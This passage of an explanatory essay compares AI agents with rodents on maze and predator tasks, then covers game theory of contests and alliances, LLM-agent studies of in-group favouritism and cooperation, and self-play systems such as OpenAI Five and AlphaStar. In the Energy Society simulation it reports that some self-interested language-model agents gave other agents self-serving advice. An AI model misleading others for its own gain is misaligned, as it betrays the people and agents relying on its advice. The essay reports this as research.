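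The comparison favours the rodents in one way, because their figures come from the end of several training sessions, while the models' scores include their first attempts. On the other hand, the models were trained on vast amounts of text, which probably included descriptions of these experiments.

Other studies suggest that having a map matters a great deal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends when shown only part of a maze. The researchers suspected that practice in mathematics and programming had not carried over to navigation.

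Even when models can see the whole maze, they may solve it very differently from an animal. According to *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), models turned an image of a maze into a grid of text, then tried paths one by one in writing, using thousands of words or word fragments on mazes that people solve at a glance. When a path was too long to write out within the limit, they stopped without an answer. This method can find a correct route, but it needs much more text as the maze grows.

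The shuttle box produced the opposite pattern from the mazes. Most of the leading models succeeded in only 10% to 40% of trials, while one of the downloadable models reached 95%. A basic Q-learning program with a table of values scored 100% in the shuttle box and 0% in the spatial mazes. Bugaud suggests that the leading models ran out of steps because they were too cautious about acting early. CheeseBench provides good evidence that the best language models can work out an unexplained task and keep track of places they have visited, but it doesn't establish that they navigate better than a rat.

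### Mice, machines and a robot predator

Similar scores can come from very different behaviour. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) had eight thirsty mice cross an arena with obstacles to reach water while a robot chased them. The robot headed for the mouse when the mouse was visible and otherwise searched places hidden from its view. If the robot got within 27.5 centimetres, the mouse received a blast of air. A reinforcement-learning agent with a learned world model did a simulated version of the task, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for being caught.

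The mice reached the goal without being caught 86% of the time, and the agent about 80%. But the mice visited 77% of the arena, and the agent only 21%. About 70% of the mice's routes followed the walls, while none of the agent's did. The mice often waited near the entrance when they couldn't see the robot. The agent never waited, and finished in about seven steps on average, half as many as the mice. The mice learned to avoid the robot after one air blast, while the agent typically needed several.

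Han and colleagues describe this as a lack of self-preservation. A simpler explanation is that the agent did what its rewards encouraged. Its caution depends on the discount factor, γ, which its designers chose. Suppose a careful route takes 14 steps and succeeds 86% of the time, while a direct one takes seven and succeeds 80% of the time. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 1 for failure, the careful route earns 0.72 on average and the direct one 0.60. If γ is 0.95, discounting reduces these to 0.35 and 0.42, favoring the direct route. If γ is 0.99, they become 0.63 and 0.56, favoring the careful one.

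The researchers' changes to the agent support this explanation. They multiplied the penalties in the agent's stored experiences by 200 and made it avoid situations where its possible actions differed greatly in value. The areas it visited then overlapped with the mice's by 86%, up from 21%. It paused at the start in about 32% of runs, close to the mice's 28%, and its runs were about as long as theirs. It still followed the walls less than they did. So machines can learn to be cautious, but here the designers had to study the mice and build the caution in, while the mice were already cautious when they entered the arena.

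A language model, ChatGPT-4, was no more careful than the original agent. Its output described moving cautiously and staying alert to the unseen predator, but it then went straight in. The trial was small because of the cost, and the model is now several generations old, but the result shows that a model's description of its plan can be a poor guide to its behavior.

### Vision, bodies and unfamiliar objects

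The evidence that machines have beaten mice is stronger for steering towards something they can see. In *Mouse vs. AI*, Schneider, Canzano and colleagues (2025) trained mice to run on a floating ball in front of screens showing a landscape of trees and grass. A target appeared somewhere in view, and the mouse had five seconds to reach it. Mice needed about 13 sessions to become experts, which meant succeeding more than 70% of the time. Teams in a 2025 competition trained AI agents on the same task, and the agents were then tested with fog and three other visual disturbances that they hadn't seen in advance.

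The organisers' own agents often failed under these conditions, while the mice did only slightly worse than usual. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning entry had an average success rate of 96.8%, and 94% in the worst condition. Its network was small, with two layers for processing images, and trained for 1.75 million steps. A much deeper network did far worse when the view changed.

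The agents had practised in fog, but the mice had trained only in clear scenes, according to the competition's website, Mouse vs AI (2025). The task is also not much like a maze, because the target is visible from the start and an agent does not need to remember the place. When Pham and colleagues added memory to their network, its score fell.

Rodents also have to control a body. In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) built a simulated rat based on measurements of real rats, with a camera on its head and 38 controllable joint movements. They trained a single network to control it in four tasks: jumping over gaps, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and tapping a ball twice at the right interval. The network had to identify each task from the camera images. The simulated rat is closer to a whole animal than a floating camera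 is, but the four tasks cover only a tiny part of what a rat does.

Later work on virtual rats has concentrated on movement. The 2024 version predicted brain activity in the motor cortex and the striatum, two regions involved in movement, according to the review *The embodied brain* (2026). In November 2026, *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* introduced a more lifelike body and software that runs many simulations at once, far faster than before. A network can therefore practice faster, but it still needs as much practice.

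The Animal-AI tests cover a wider range of abilities, with 900 tasks based on animal experiments, such as finding food behind a wall, remembering an object that is out of sight, or using a tool. In 2019, more than 60 entrants competed to build an agent that could handle these tasks without having seen them. Children aged 6 to 10 did much better than the best entries, according to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023). The best agents were well behind in seven of the ten categories, and *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) lists retrieving food among the three exceptions.

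Language models later took some of the same tests. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave three of them 40 tasks that 59 children had already done. The models saw images from inside the arena and replied with simple commands to go forward or turn. They could complete tasks of this kind without special training, but the children did better. The result covers only models from 2024, and it doesn't show that they were below rat level, because the study didn't compare them with rats.

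Robots have since used similar models in real buildings. *OpenFrontier* (2026) describes a robot that searches without a map for an object named in words. It identifies the edges of the area it has seen, and a model that handles both images and text estimates which edge is most likely to lead to the object. A rat can't follow a written instruction or know in advance that a sofa is probably in the living room. But the robot relies on knowledge about homes that would be of little use in a dark maze of identical corridors.

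### Which rodent abilities machines have matched

Machines have clearly matched rodents at finding a route through a known layout, which is a routine problem for a computer. They have also matched rodents at reaching a visible target in poor conditions. The best language models appear at least as good as rats at remembering which places they have visited during a task, though the evidence comes from text. In each case, the machine had a map, could see its goal, or had far more practice than an animal gets.

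Machines still trail mice most clearly in learning an unfamiliar maze from the inside. A mouse explores without being told to, keeps track of its own position, and needs only about ten rewards. No system in these comparisons did all of this. The best current models are newer than those tested, so they may have narrowed the gap in mazes they can see only in part. A fair test would give them a mouse's view of the labyrinth, no coordinates, and an hour's worth of moves.

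Machines have not matched the mice's reaction to a single bad experience either. Han and colleagues' changes made their agent more cautious by the end of training, but that is different from learning to avoid a danger after meeting it once. Learning from one failure matters in contests between groups, because a state or company may not survive the several failures an agent needs to learn. Hassabis's larger goal, an AI that can do everything a rat can, also requires one system to combine all these abilities in one body. The systems that come closest to a rat in each respect are separate programs. One steers through fog, another moves like a rat, and a third remembers where it has been.

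## What opponents and allies add to the problem

Once a mouse has found the shortest route through a maze to water, that route stays the best one until someone moves the water or closes a passage. An opponent who expects the mouse to take a particular route can make that route the worst one. Allies can also cause problems by leaving for a better offer or letting others do the work. Game theory has a simple model for each of these problems.

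### An opponent removes the best route

Suppose a mouse can leave its burrow by two exits. One leads to food worth 3 and the other to food worth 1. A predator can guard only one exit, and it chooses at the same moment as the mouse. If the mouse picks the guarded exit, it gets nothing. Whatever the mouse gains, the predator loses, so this is a zero-sum game.

If the mouse always took the richer exit, the predator would guard it and the mouse would go hungry. Always taking the poorer exit would fail for the same reason. The mouse therefore needs a mixed strategy, meaning one that chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Let p be the probability that the mouse takes the richer exit and q the probability that the predator guards it. On average the mouse gets

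3p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

When the predator guards the richer exit, the mouse expects 1 − p. When the predator guards the poorer one, the mouse expects 3p. A clever predator will choose whichever is smaller, so the mouse does best by making them equal:

1 − p = 3p, which gives p = 1/4

In equilibrium, the predator has to make the two exits equally attractive to the mouse. If it guards the richer exit with probability q, that exit is worth 3(1 − q) to the mouse and the poorer one is worth q, so q = 3/4. The mouse takes the richer exit only a quarter of the time, and its expected payoff is 0.75.

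The mouse mostly avoids the better food because the predator is usually waiting there. If the richer exit were worth 9, the mouse would take it only one time in ten and would get 0.9 on average. Tripling that value would barely help the mouse, because the predator would guard the exit more closely.

The equilibrium strategy guarantees the mouse an average of 0.75 whatever the predator does, but it doesn't take advantage of the predator's mistakes. Against a predator that always guarded the poorer exit, an observant mouse could earn 3 every time, while the equilibrium mouse would still average 0.75. Similarly, the rats that chose almost at random against a strong prediction program later missed a pattern that would have earned them more.

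### Learning while others learn

The usual model of a single learner is a Markov decision process. It consists of situations, actions, rewards and a rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation s′. "Markov" means that the present situation and action are enough to determine these probabilities, so the earlier history doesn't matter. In a stochastic game, several agents act at once, and what happens next depends on all of them:

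P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Each agent also has its own reward, which depends on everyone's actions. The agents may want the same thing, opposite things, or something in between.

The two exits become a simple stochastic game if a guarded exit sends the mouse back for another attempt. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. Let V be what the mouse expects before it chooses. A blocked attempt is now worth 0.9V instead of nothing, and the mouse again has to make the predator's two options equal:

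0.9Vp + (1 − p) = 3p + 0.9V(1 − p)

Each side of the equation is the mouse's expected payoff, so both equal V. Solving for V and p gives a V of about 0.995 and a p of about 0.05. Guarding the poorer exit now hardly hurts the mouse, because another attempt is worth almost as much as the food there. The predator therefore guards the richer exit about 95% of the time, and the mouse nearly always settles for the poorer one. The right choice now depends on what the players will do later as well as what they do at the moment.

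This calculation assumes that both players already know the game. If they have to learn it by trial and error, each changes the problem the other is trying to solve. The mouse finds the richer exit blocked and switches to the poorer one. The predator notices and follows, so the mouse switches back. Their estimates may never settle, because each is based on behaviour that the opponent has since changed.

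More experience doesn't necessarily solve this problem. A lone learner in a fixed maze can safely replay old memories because the corridors haven't moved, but a mouse that replays last week's encounters with a predator may be practising against behaviour the predator has since changed. Q-learning has a related flaw in this setting, because the value of the best next action depends on what the opponent does.

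### Skill is not always a single ladder

A can beat B, and B can beat C, without A beating C. Mathematicians call such a relation non-transitive. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so no amount of practice will turn "always play rock" into a strategy that beats both paper and scissors.

Rating systems have trouble with such cycles. The Elo system, which chess organisations use, gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. If one player always chose rock, another always chose paper and a third always chose scissors, all three would get equal ratings. Elo would predict an even contest between any two of them, although the winner is certain. If nine more rock players joined, the paper player's rating would rise without any improvement in its play. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice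 Theory* (2023) identifies this sensitivity to near-identical players as a weakness of Elo.

Cycles also occur in games that people take seriously. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the strategies in many games form the shape of a toy top standing on its point. Height represents overall strength, and width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The few strategies at the bottom lose to almost everything. The middle is wide because average players can have many styles, each good against some and bad against others. Near the top, cycles become rarer and the result depends more on skill.

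Part of their case is a proof that long cycles exist. Suppose two programs can use their opening moves to signal which strategy each is playing. They can then look up the pair in a table that fixes the winner, and the program marked as the loser can lose on purpose. If each program can send *n* bits while either could still win, any pattern of results among about 2ⁿ strategies is possible, including one very long cycle.

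In noughts and crosses, each player can send 5.58 bits, enough for a cycle of 47 strategies. In Go, each can send at least 1,000 bits, enough for a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof uses strategies that no sensible person would play, and it doesn't show that ordinary players form long cycles. To investigate that, Czarnecki and colleagues analysed strategies from nine real games and found the shape they had predicted.

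Cycles, in which player A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, also occur in human play. *JiangJun* (2023) examined more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found that cycles were strongest among players with middling ratings. Researchers have found them in human chess and among Go programs too. A grandmaster will still beat a beginner whatever their styles, but ratings are less useful for predicting a match between two average players.

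Elo can mislead even when there are no cycles, as Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) found in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Suppose Ann beats both Bob and Carol 55% of the time, while Bob beats Carol 95% of the time. Only Ann is favored against both opponents. But if each pair plays equally often, Bob wins 70% of his games and Ann only 55%, so Elo ranks Bob first and wrongly predicts that he will usually beat Ann. Bob is better at reliably beating a weak opponent, which is a different skill from beating a strong one.

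When strategies beat each other in a cycle, a learning agent can beat its previous version without making progress. It might learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, and then rock again. A common remedy is league training, in which the agent faces a population of opponents, including its own earlier versions.

### Three players and unstable alliances

The mouse's guarantee of 0.75 depends on the game having only two players, with opposite interests, and a third player can remove it. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails in secret. If one differs from the other two, that person pays them 1 coin each. If all three match, nobody pays.

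One equilibrium is for all three to choose at random. Each person is the odd one out a quarter of the time, paying 2 coins, and receives 1 coin half the time, so everyone breaks even on average. Now suppose two of them secretly agree to make the same choice. The third, still choosing at random, differs from them half the time and so loses an average of 1 coin per round, despite keeping to the equilibrium strategy. If the partners pick their shared choice by tossing a coin in private, no other strategy will help the third player either.

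Even without a secret deal, the players might expect different equilibria. Everyone choosing heads is also an equilibrium, since anyone who switched alone would lose 2 coins, and so is everyone choosing tails. A player who chooses heads while the others choose tails is following one of these equilibria but still loses 2 coins. With more than two players, an agent therefore has to judge which conventions the others follow and who might be working together. Computing an equilibrium also becomes much harder. Bertrand and colleagues note that computer scientists consider the general problem intractable for games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum, meaning that no known method stays fast as the games grow.

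Alliances are also hard to keep stable. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol must divide 90 coins, and any two of them can impose a division by majority vote. They start with 30 each. Ann and Bob can vote to take 45 each and leave Carol with nothing. Carol can then offer Bob 50 and keep 40. Ann, who now has nothing, can offer Carol 45 and keep 45. Bob can respond with another offer, and so on.

No cleverer division would stop this. Let the shares be *a*, *b* and *c*, adding up to 90. At least one person must receive something, so suppose *c* is greater than 0. The other two can then vote for

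a + c/2, b + c/2, 0

This still adds up to 90, and both are better off. The same argument applies whoever has the positive share, so in every division some pair can do better by breaking away. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group would break away from, and here it is empty.

Alliances can still last despite the proof. A binding contract or a deadline could end the bargaining, and a player who thinks ahead might refuse the highest offer if a lower one is safer. Bob could turn down Carol's 50 coins because he sees that, once he accepts, Ann and Carol might make a deal without him. But this requires him to predict how the others will bargain, and promises alone may not bind them.

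### Groups that must cooperate inside

When the competitors are groups, each member also has a reason to let the others do the work. A standard model of this problem has two groups whose total efforts are X and Y. The first group wins with probability

X / (X + Y)

Suppose each group has five members, each unit of effort lowers the payoff of whoever makes it by 1, and every member of the winning group gains V = 36, including those who made no effort.

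In an uncoordinated group, each member considers only their own gain. If the second group is uncoordinated, one more small unit of effort raises its chance of winning at a rate of X/(X + Y)². Its members keep adding effort until their own expected gain just covers the cost:

36X / (X + Y)² = 1

If the first group is coordinated, it counts the gain to all five members:

5 × 36Y / (X + Y)² = 1

These equations can both hold only if X = 5Y, so the coordinated group wins with probability 5/6. Substituting 5Y for X in the first equation gives 180Y/36Y² = 1, so Y = 5 and X = 25. The two groups have the same size, costs and prize. The coordinated group puts in five times as much effort only because its members take account of what winning is worth to one another.

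But coordination doesn't always leave people better off. The table below gives each member's average gain after costs, assuming that group members share the effort equally.

| | Rivals uncoordinated | Rivals coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Own group uncoordinated | 16.2 | 5 |
| Own group coordinated | 25 | 9 |

As in an arms race between two countries, each group does better by coordinating, whatever the other does. But if both coordinate, each makes 45 units of effort, their chances of winning are still even, and their members gain only 9 instead of the 16.2 they would gain if neither coordinated.

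The model also predicts that adding members to an uncoordinated group doesn't change its total effort, because each new member's effort replaces someone else's. A coordinated group of five would therefore beat an uncoordinated group of 500 as often as it would beat an uncoordinated group of five, but real groups do not behave this way.

### How people behave in group contests

People in experiments put in far more effort than this theory predicts. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2007) used the same rule for winning in *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, and gave each member of the winning side 1,000 points. Students at the University of Nottingham played alone or in teams of four and faced the same opponents for 20 rounds. In each round, they could keep their points or spend them on tokens that raised their side's chance of winning.

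If each person cared only about their own points, each side should have spent 250 points, whatever its size. People playing alone spent 498 on average, and teams spent 1,035. Spending fell with practice, and in the last five rounds teams facing other teams spent 642, while people in one-to-one contests spent 448. That difference was no longer statistically significant, but teams were still spending well over twice the predicted amount.

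The behavior of people who played alone helps explain this. They spent about twice the predicted 250, as if winning were worth twice as much to them as the points. If team members had the same taste for winning but didn't cooperate, their team should also have spent about 500. Being in a team seems to have roughly doubled spending again, at least in the early rounds. The team average of 1,035 is also close to the 1,000 the theory predicts if both teams coordinate fully.

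The teams reached that figure through unequal effort, however. In the last quarter of the experiment, the lowest contributor in a team facing another team spent 12% as much as the highest. The same people tended to be the top contributors throughout, and the researchers compared them to activists. A team's strength depended heavily on a few committed members, whom a model of identical, self-interested people leaves out.

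Both individuals and teams adjusted their spending to what a lone opponent had spent in the previous round, but they hardly responded when the opponent was a team. Abbink and colleagues suggest that a team's behaviour may look too erratic to be worth reacting to, since its four members each decide separately how much to spend.

In another version of the experiment, team members could punish one another after each round, paying 1 point to take 3 points from a teammate. In the final rounds, teams that could punish spent more than twice as much as teams that couldn't. The two competing teams together spent more than three-quarters of the prize's value, or over 1,500 points per team, which is more than even fully coordinated teams should spend. With the cost of punishment included, the losses exceeded the value of the prize. Punishment led members to contribute more than was worthwhile for their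 team.

Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, reviewed the experimental research and found that groups almost always made more effort than theory predicted, sometimes five times as much. Larger groups usually beat smaller ones, even where theory gave the smaller group the advantage. People may try harder because they enjoy winning, feel loyal to teammates, or want to hurt the other side. The evidence is weaker for hostility than for loyalty, since in many studies people helped their own group without trying to harm the other.

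Free-riding also depends on how a group combines its members' efforts. There was almost none when the weakest contributor determined the result, because anyone who held back would hurt the whole group. When only the best contributor counted, weak players left most of the work to strong ones. A company whose success depends on one brilliant product may therefore need less cooperation than an army whose line can break at its weakest point.

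Letting members of a group talk to one another helped them coordinate, but it often made the contest more wasteful. In one series of experiments, groups kept choosing to communicate even though this reduced their earnings. This is consistent with the table of gains, since coordination helps each group individually but hurts them when both do it. Communication between rival groups could have the opposite effect and make the contest less intense.

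### Groups of language-model agents

It isn't yet clear whether language models would behave like people in such a contest. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed 15 comparisons of models and people in strategic games and found none that used this type of contest. The evidence comes from related games, and much of it depends on what researchers told the agents to do.

The closest match in its mathematics involves individuals rather than groups. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. In the two-agent version, an agent that bid *x* while its rival bid *y* earned

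2x / (x + y) − x

This is the same formula as in the contest, except that it gives each agent's share of the prize instead of its chance of winning. In equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If each bid only 0.1, they would still get equal shares, but each would earn 0.9.

When the researchers told agents to consider only the current round, the agents moved to the equilibrium. In another version, the researchers explained in the prompt that lower bids would benefit everyone, and recommended bidding low, matching a cooperative rival and punishing an exploitative one. These agents cut their bids and earned more. The model could carry out a fairly subtle plan, but the researchers had supplied most of it. When there were more agents and each could see only the total of the others' bids, cooperation broke down.

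In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) divided six copies of the same small model into two teams of three and had them play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In this game, the players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. The researchers compared play without teams, matches only between rival teams, and matches both within and between teams. The table shows the share of cooperative moves.

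| Model | No teams | Rival teams only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the combined tournament, mainly with their own teammates. Tonini and Galke conclude that competition between groups can strengthen cooperation inside them, as it seems to in people. But much of the effect may have a simpler explanation. The agents in the combined tournament had instructions to seek a high score for their group as well as for themselves, and cooperating with a teammate always raises the group's total, from 5 to 6 points if the teammate cooperates and from 2 to 5 if not.

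This explanation doesn't as easily account for why Qwen3 and Phi4 were also more cooperative in the first round of each match, when they didn't know their opponent's team. But the estimates were uncertain, and an agent that can't identify its teammates still has some reason to cooperate, because its opponent may be one. The researchers didn't compare the teams' scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether more cooperative teams would win.

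Giving agents a common goal can change their behaviour even without a rival group. In *The Energy Society* (2026), Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli put five small models in a simulated economy where generating text used up energy and answering questions correctly earned it. An agent that ran out stopped working until another gave it energy. When the agents' goal was to maximise the group's total energy, they donated to revive one another, sometimes running out themselves. When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, they rarely chose outright sabotage, but some gave others self-serving advice.

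### Do agents take their own group's side?

Agents may also favour their own group without being told to. Psychologists study this in people by dividing them into arbitrary groups and asking them to share out money or points. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) did the same with 64 language-model agents in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. The agents gave more to members of their own group, but the difference disappeared when the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human.

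The agents in that experiment divided points between others, so they gave up nothing by being generous. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) found that this strongly affects favoritism. Chen tested 15 models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic in small societies, usually of eight agents, with group names such as Blue and Gold. In one version of the task, an agent divided 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could keep none. Twelve of the OpenAI models showed a large bias from the names alone, typically giving about 6 points more to their own side. When the agents could keep points for themselves, the typical gap fell to about 2.

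Seeing how others behaved mattered more. After watching groups share points for ten rounds, 11 of the OpenAI models increased their bias by roughly 3.5 to 8 points. When Chen replaced the real history with an invented one in which everyone had shared equally, the bias almost vanished. When the invented history showed an agent's own group favouring the other side, the agent did so too. This happened with every model, and Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to what they had seen rather than forming a lasting attachment to their group.

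OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, partly because all the agents in its society had begun by sharing equally. When Chen gave it an invented history in which each group favoured itself, it gave its own side 5.6 points more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was more resistant to the same history, with a gap of 0.8 points.

The stronger models also responded to how individuals behaved. Eleven of the OpenAI models preferred a generous outsider to a member of their own group who had treated them badly, while the four smallest models still preferred their own group. An agent that goes only by group membership could miss a useful ally among its rivals and might keep rewarding a teammate who contributes nothing.

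Chen also tested whether agents would leave their group. When they could join another group without giving up points, even a richer one, agents from eight of the OpenAI models never accepted, and those from six others accepted at most 10% of the time. Most said that their own group had treated them well. With 14 of the 15 models, however, 92% to 100% of agents gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave after members of their own group had repeatedly targeted them.

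This differs from the endless bargaining over 90 coins, where someone always has a reason to leave. Loyalty could keep such an alliance together, but a partner who knows that an agent won't leave has less reason to offer it a fair share.

Group size affects whether cooperation survives. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread. Selfish strategies took over in every game when groups had 64 members, but in groups of four, strategies that favoured the common good remained widespread in two of the three games.

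Chance may explain the difference. If half of a population is cooperative and groups form at random, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of cooperators. These groups do well and their strategy spreads, even though a cooperator in a mixed group earns less than a selfish member. In groups of 64, the chance of an all-cooperative group is about one in 18 quintillion, so cooperators almost never get this advantage.

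*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) found a similar conflict in a game where a group has to raise enough money together to avoid a loss. When agents in a single group copied whoever earned the most, those that contributed least had the advantage and the group succeeded less often. In a larger population that mixed at random, agents that paid exactly their fair share had the advantage, provided the risk of loss was moderate or high. But agents that contribute equally aren't necessarily thinking strategically. If the instructions give both the target and the number of rounds, an agent can divide the target by the number of rounds and split the result equally among the group, without considering what its partners do.

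## How self-play produced strong teams in video games

In 2018 and 2019, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI built programs that beat skilled people at three video games. Two of these, Capture the Flag and Dota 2, are team games, and programs filled every position on the team. In the third, StarCraft II, a single program commanded an army. All three systems relied on some form of self-play, in which an agent learns by playing copies or earlier versions of itself.

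### The self-play loop

The current agent plays many games against a copy of itself, and the game's rules determine who won. Reinforcement learning then makes the agent more likely to repeat the winning side's actions. Every so often, the system saves a frozen copy of the agent in a pool of past opponents, and the loop starts again. The games stay challenging because the opponent improves as fast as the agent. Nobody has to supply examples of good play.

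The pool guards against forgetting. An agent that plays only its latest version may lose the ability to beat older strategies and end up going round in cycles. OpenAI's Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, therefore played past versions in 20% of its games. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain how it chose them. Each past version *i* had a quality score qᵢ, and a higher score made the system more likely to pick it. When the current agent beat that version, the score fell:

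qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N pᵢ)

Here N is the number of versions in the pool and pᵢ is the probability of picking version *i*. A version that won kept its score. Versions that the agent always beat gradually dropped out, while those that could still beat it came up more often. Dividing by pᵢ compensates for rarely chosen versions having few chances to lose points.

### Populations and leagues

DeepMind's Capture the Flag project trained 30 agents together, drawing each agent's teammates and opponents from this group. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) found that an agent learned nothing if its only reward was the result of the match, which came after 4,500 actions. They therefore gave each agent its own internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag. Weaker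 agents periodically copied the networks and internal rewards of stronger ones, with occasional random changes of 20%. Reinforcement learning improved play from moment to moment, while this slower selection favoured internal rewards that led to wins. Early in training, the agents gave a lot of weight to picking up the flag. Later they gave less weight to that and twice as much to stopping the other team from scoring.

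AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, used a more elaborate population called a league. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues tested different ways of choosing opponents on a reduced version of the task. Pure self-play produced an agent with an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 from the best mixture of opponents. But this average rating didn't show how much the agent had forgotten about beating its past versions. It won only 46% of its games against the hardest of them, compared with about 70% for the mixture.

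The mixture combined self-play with games against the hardest past opponents. If the agent beats an opponent with probability *x*, that opponent gets a weight of

(1 − x)ᵏ

where a larger *k* favours hard opponents more strongly. Suppose the agent beats three past players 100%, 80% and 40% of the time, and *k* is 2. Their weights are 0, 0.04 and 0.36, so the agent never plays the first, plays the second in 10% of games and the third in 90%. Choosing at random would waste a third of the games on a player it always beats.

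The full league also contained agents trained to find weaknesses. Its three main agents, one for each StarCraft race, tried to beat every opponent. Three "main exploiters" trained only against the main agents, and six "league exploiters" searched for strategies that would defeat the whole league. Exploiters didn't need to be good all round. DeepMind's October 2019 article *AlphaStar* compares them to friends who help a player practise by attacking flaws in the player's game. In the reduced task, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

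### Capture the Flag: pairs on unfamiliar maps

In Capture the Flag, two teams try to carry each other's flag home within five minutes. A team can score only while its own flag is safe at its base, so it has to defend as well as attack. Tagging an opponent sends that player back to their own base. DeepMind's agents trained in pairs on a modified version of Quake III Arena, with a newly generated map for every match. Each agent controlled one player, saw only that player's screen, and had no private way to communicate with its partner.

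Jaderberg and colleagues held a tournament for 40 people with experience of first-person games, mixing them at random with agents on maps that none of them had seen. A pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of people. A person beat a pair of agents only when partnered with an agent, and then only about 5% of the time. The people weren't allowed to talk to one another, which probably made it harder for them to coordinate.

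The agents also had faster reactions and better aim. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after about 258 milliseconds and hit 80% of the time, compared with 559 milliseconds and 48% for people. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) tested how much this mattered by training agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. Strong human players still won only 21% of their games against these agents.

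Two professional games testers, who could talk freely to each other, found a weakness. They played the same pair of agents repeatedly on one complex map, drew the agents' usual routes and planned ways round them. After six hours they could win consistently. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games. The agents could handle new maps, but their networks were fixed by that stage, so they could not adapt when an opponent had worked out their habits.

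### OpenAI Five: five copies of one network

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls a hero with special abilities, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game takes about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted about 7.5 times a second, or roughly 20,000 times per game, whereas a game of Go has about 150 moves.

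Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes, one each. Teammates in Dota share what they see, so the copies received almost the same information. Each copy also received an input identifying its hero and kept its own memory of the game.

Long games make the discount factor γ important. Berner and colleagues estimate how far ahead rewards matter with a simple formula, in which T is the time between actions:

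H = T / (1 − γ)

With T at 0.133 seconds and γ at 0.9993, the horizon H is about three minutes. When the researchers continued training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, the agent won more often. These horizons are long for a game-playing program but still shorter than a match.

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It had lost both its games at a major tournament the previous August. After beating OG, it played the public for four days and won 99.4% of 7,257 games, losing 42 to 29 teams. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play had properly begun. Without those games, its win rate is still 99.0%.

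The match with OG, however, used a restricted version of the game. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the organisers removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts bought OpenAI Five's equipment. It received the state of the game as data and could take in everything visible at once, while a person has to click around the map.

Extending OpenAI Five to more heroes proved harder than early tests had suggested. In short training runs, increasing the number of heroes from 17 to 80 slowed learning by only about 20%. But OpenAI (2019) reported that after several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, the system played the new ones at about the 95th percentile of human players and wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match.

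Changes to the rules also required help from OpenAI's engineers. Whenever the game's publisher released a new version, they adapted the network so that it kept most of its skill, then resumed training instead of starting again. They did this more than 20 times in ten months, to handle changes to the game or to the network itself. Later they trained a new agent from scratch on the final version. The training took two months and about a fifth of the computing, and the new agent beat the old one in more than 98% of games.

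### AlphaStar: one commander

A StarCraft II player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. There can be 200 units on the field at once, according to Smithsonian Magazine. AlphaStar played one-on-one matches, and a single network gave all the orders to its units, which had no goals of their own and could not refuse to fight or leave the work to others. AlphaStar's success is therefore evidence about planning against an opponent and coordinating many units from the centre, but not about how separate agents learn to cooperate.

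AlphaStar also relied more on human play than the other two systems did. It began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, and this alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. In the reduced task, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of only 149, while one that made full use of the data reached 1,540. StarCraft offers around 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a player must make thousands of choices before learning the result, so random exploration almost never finds a complete strategy.

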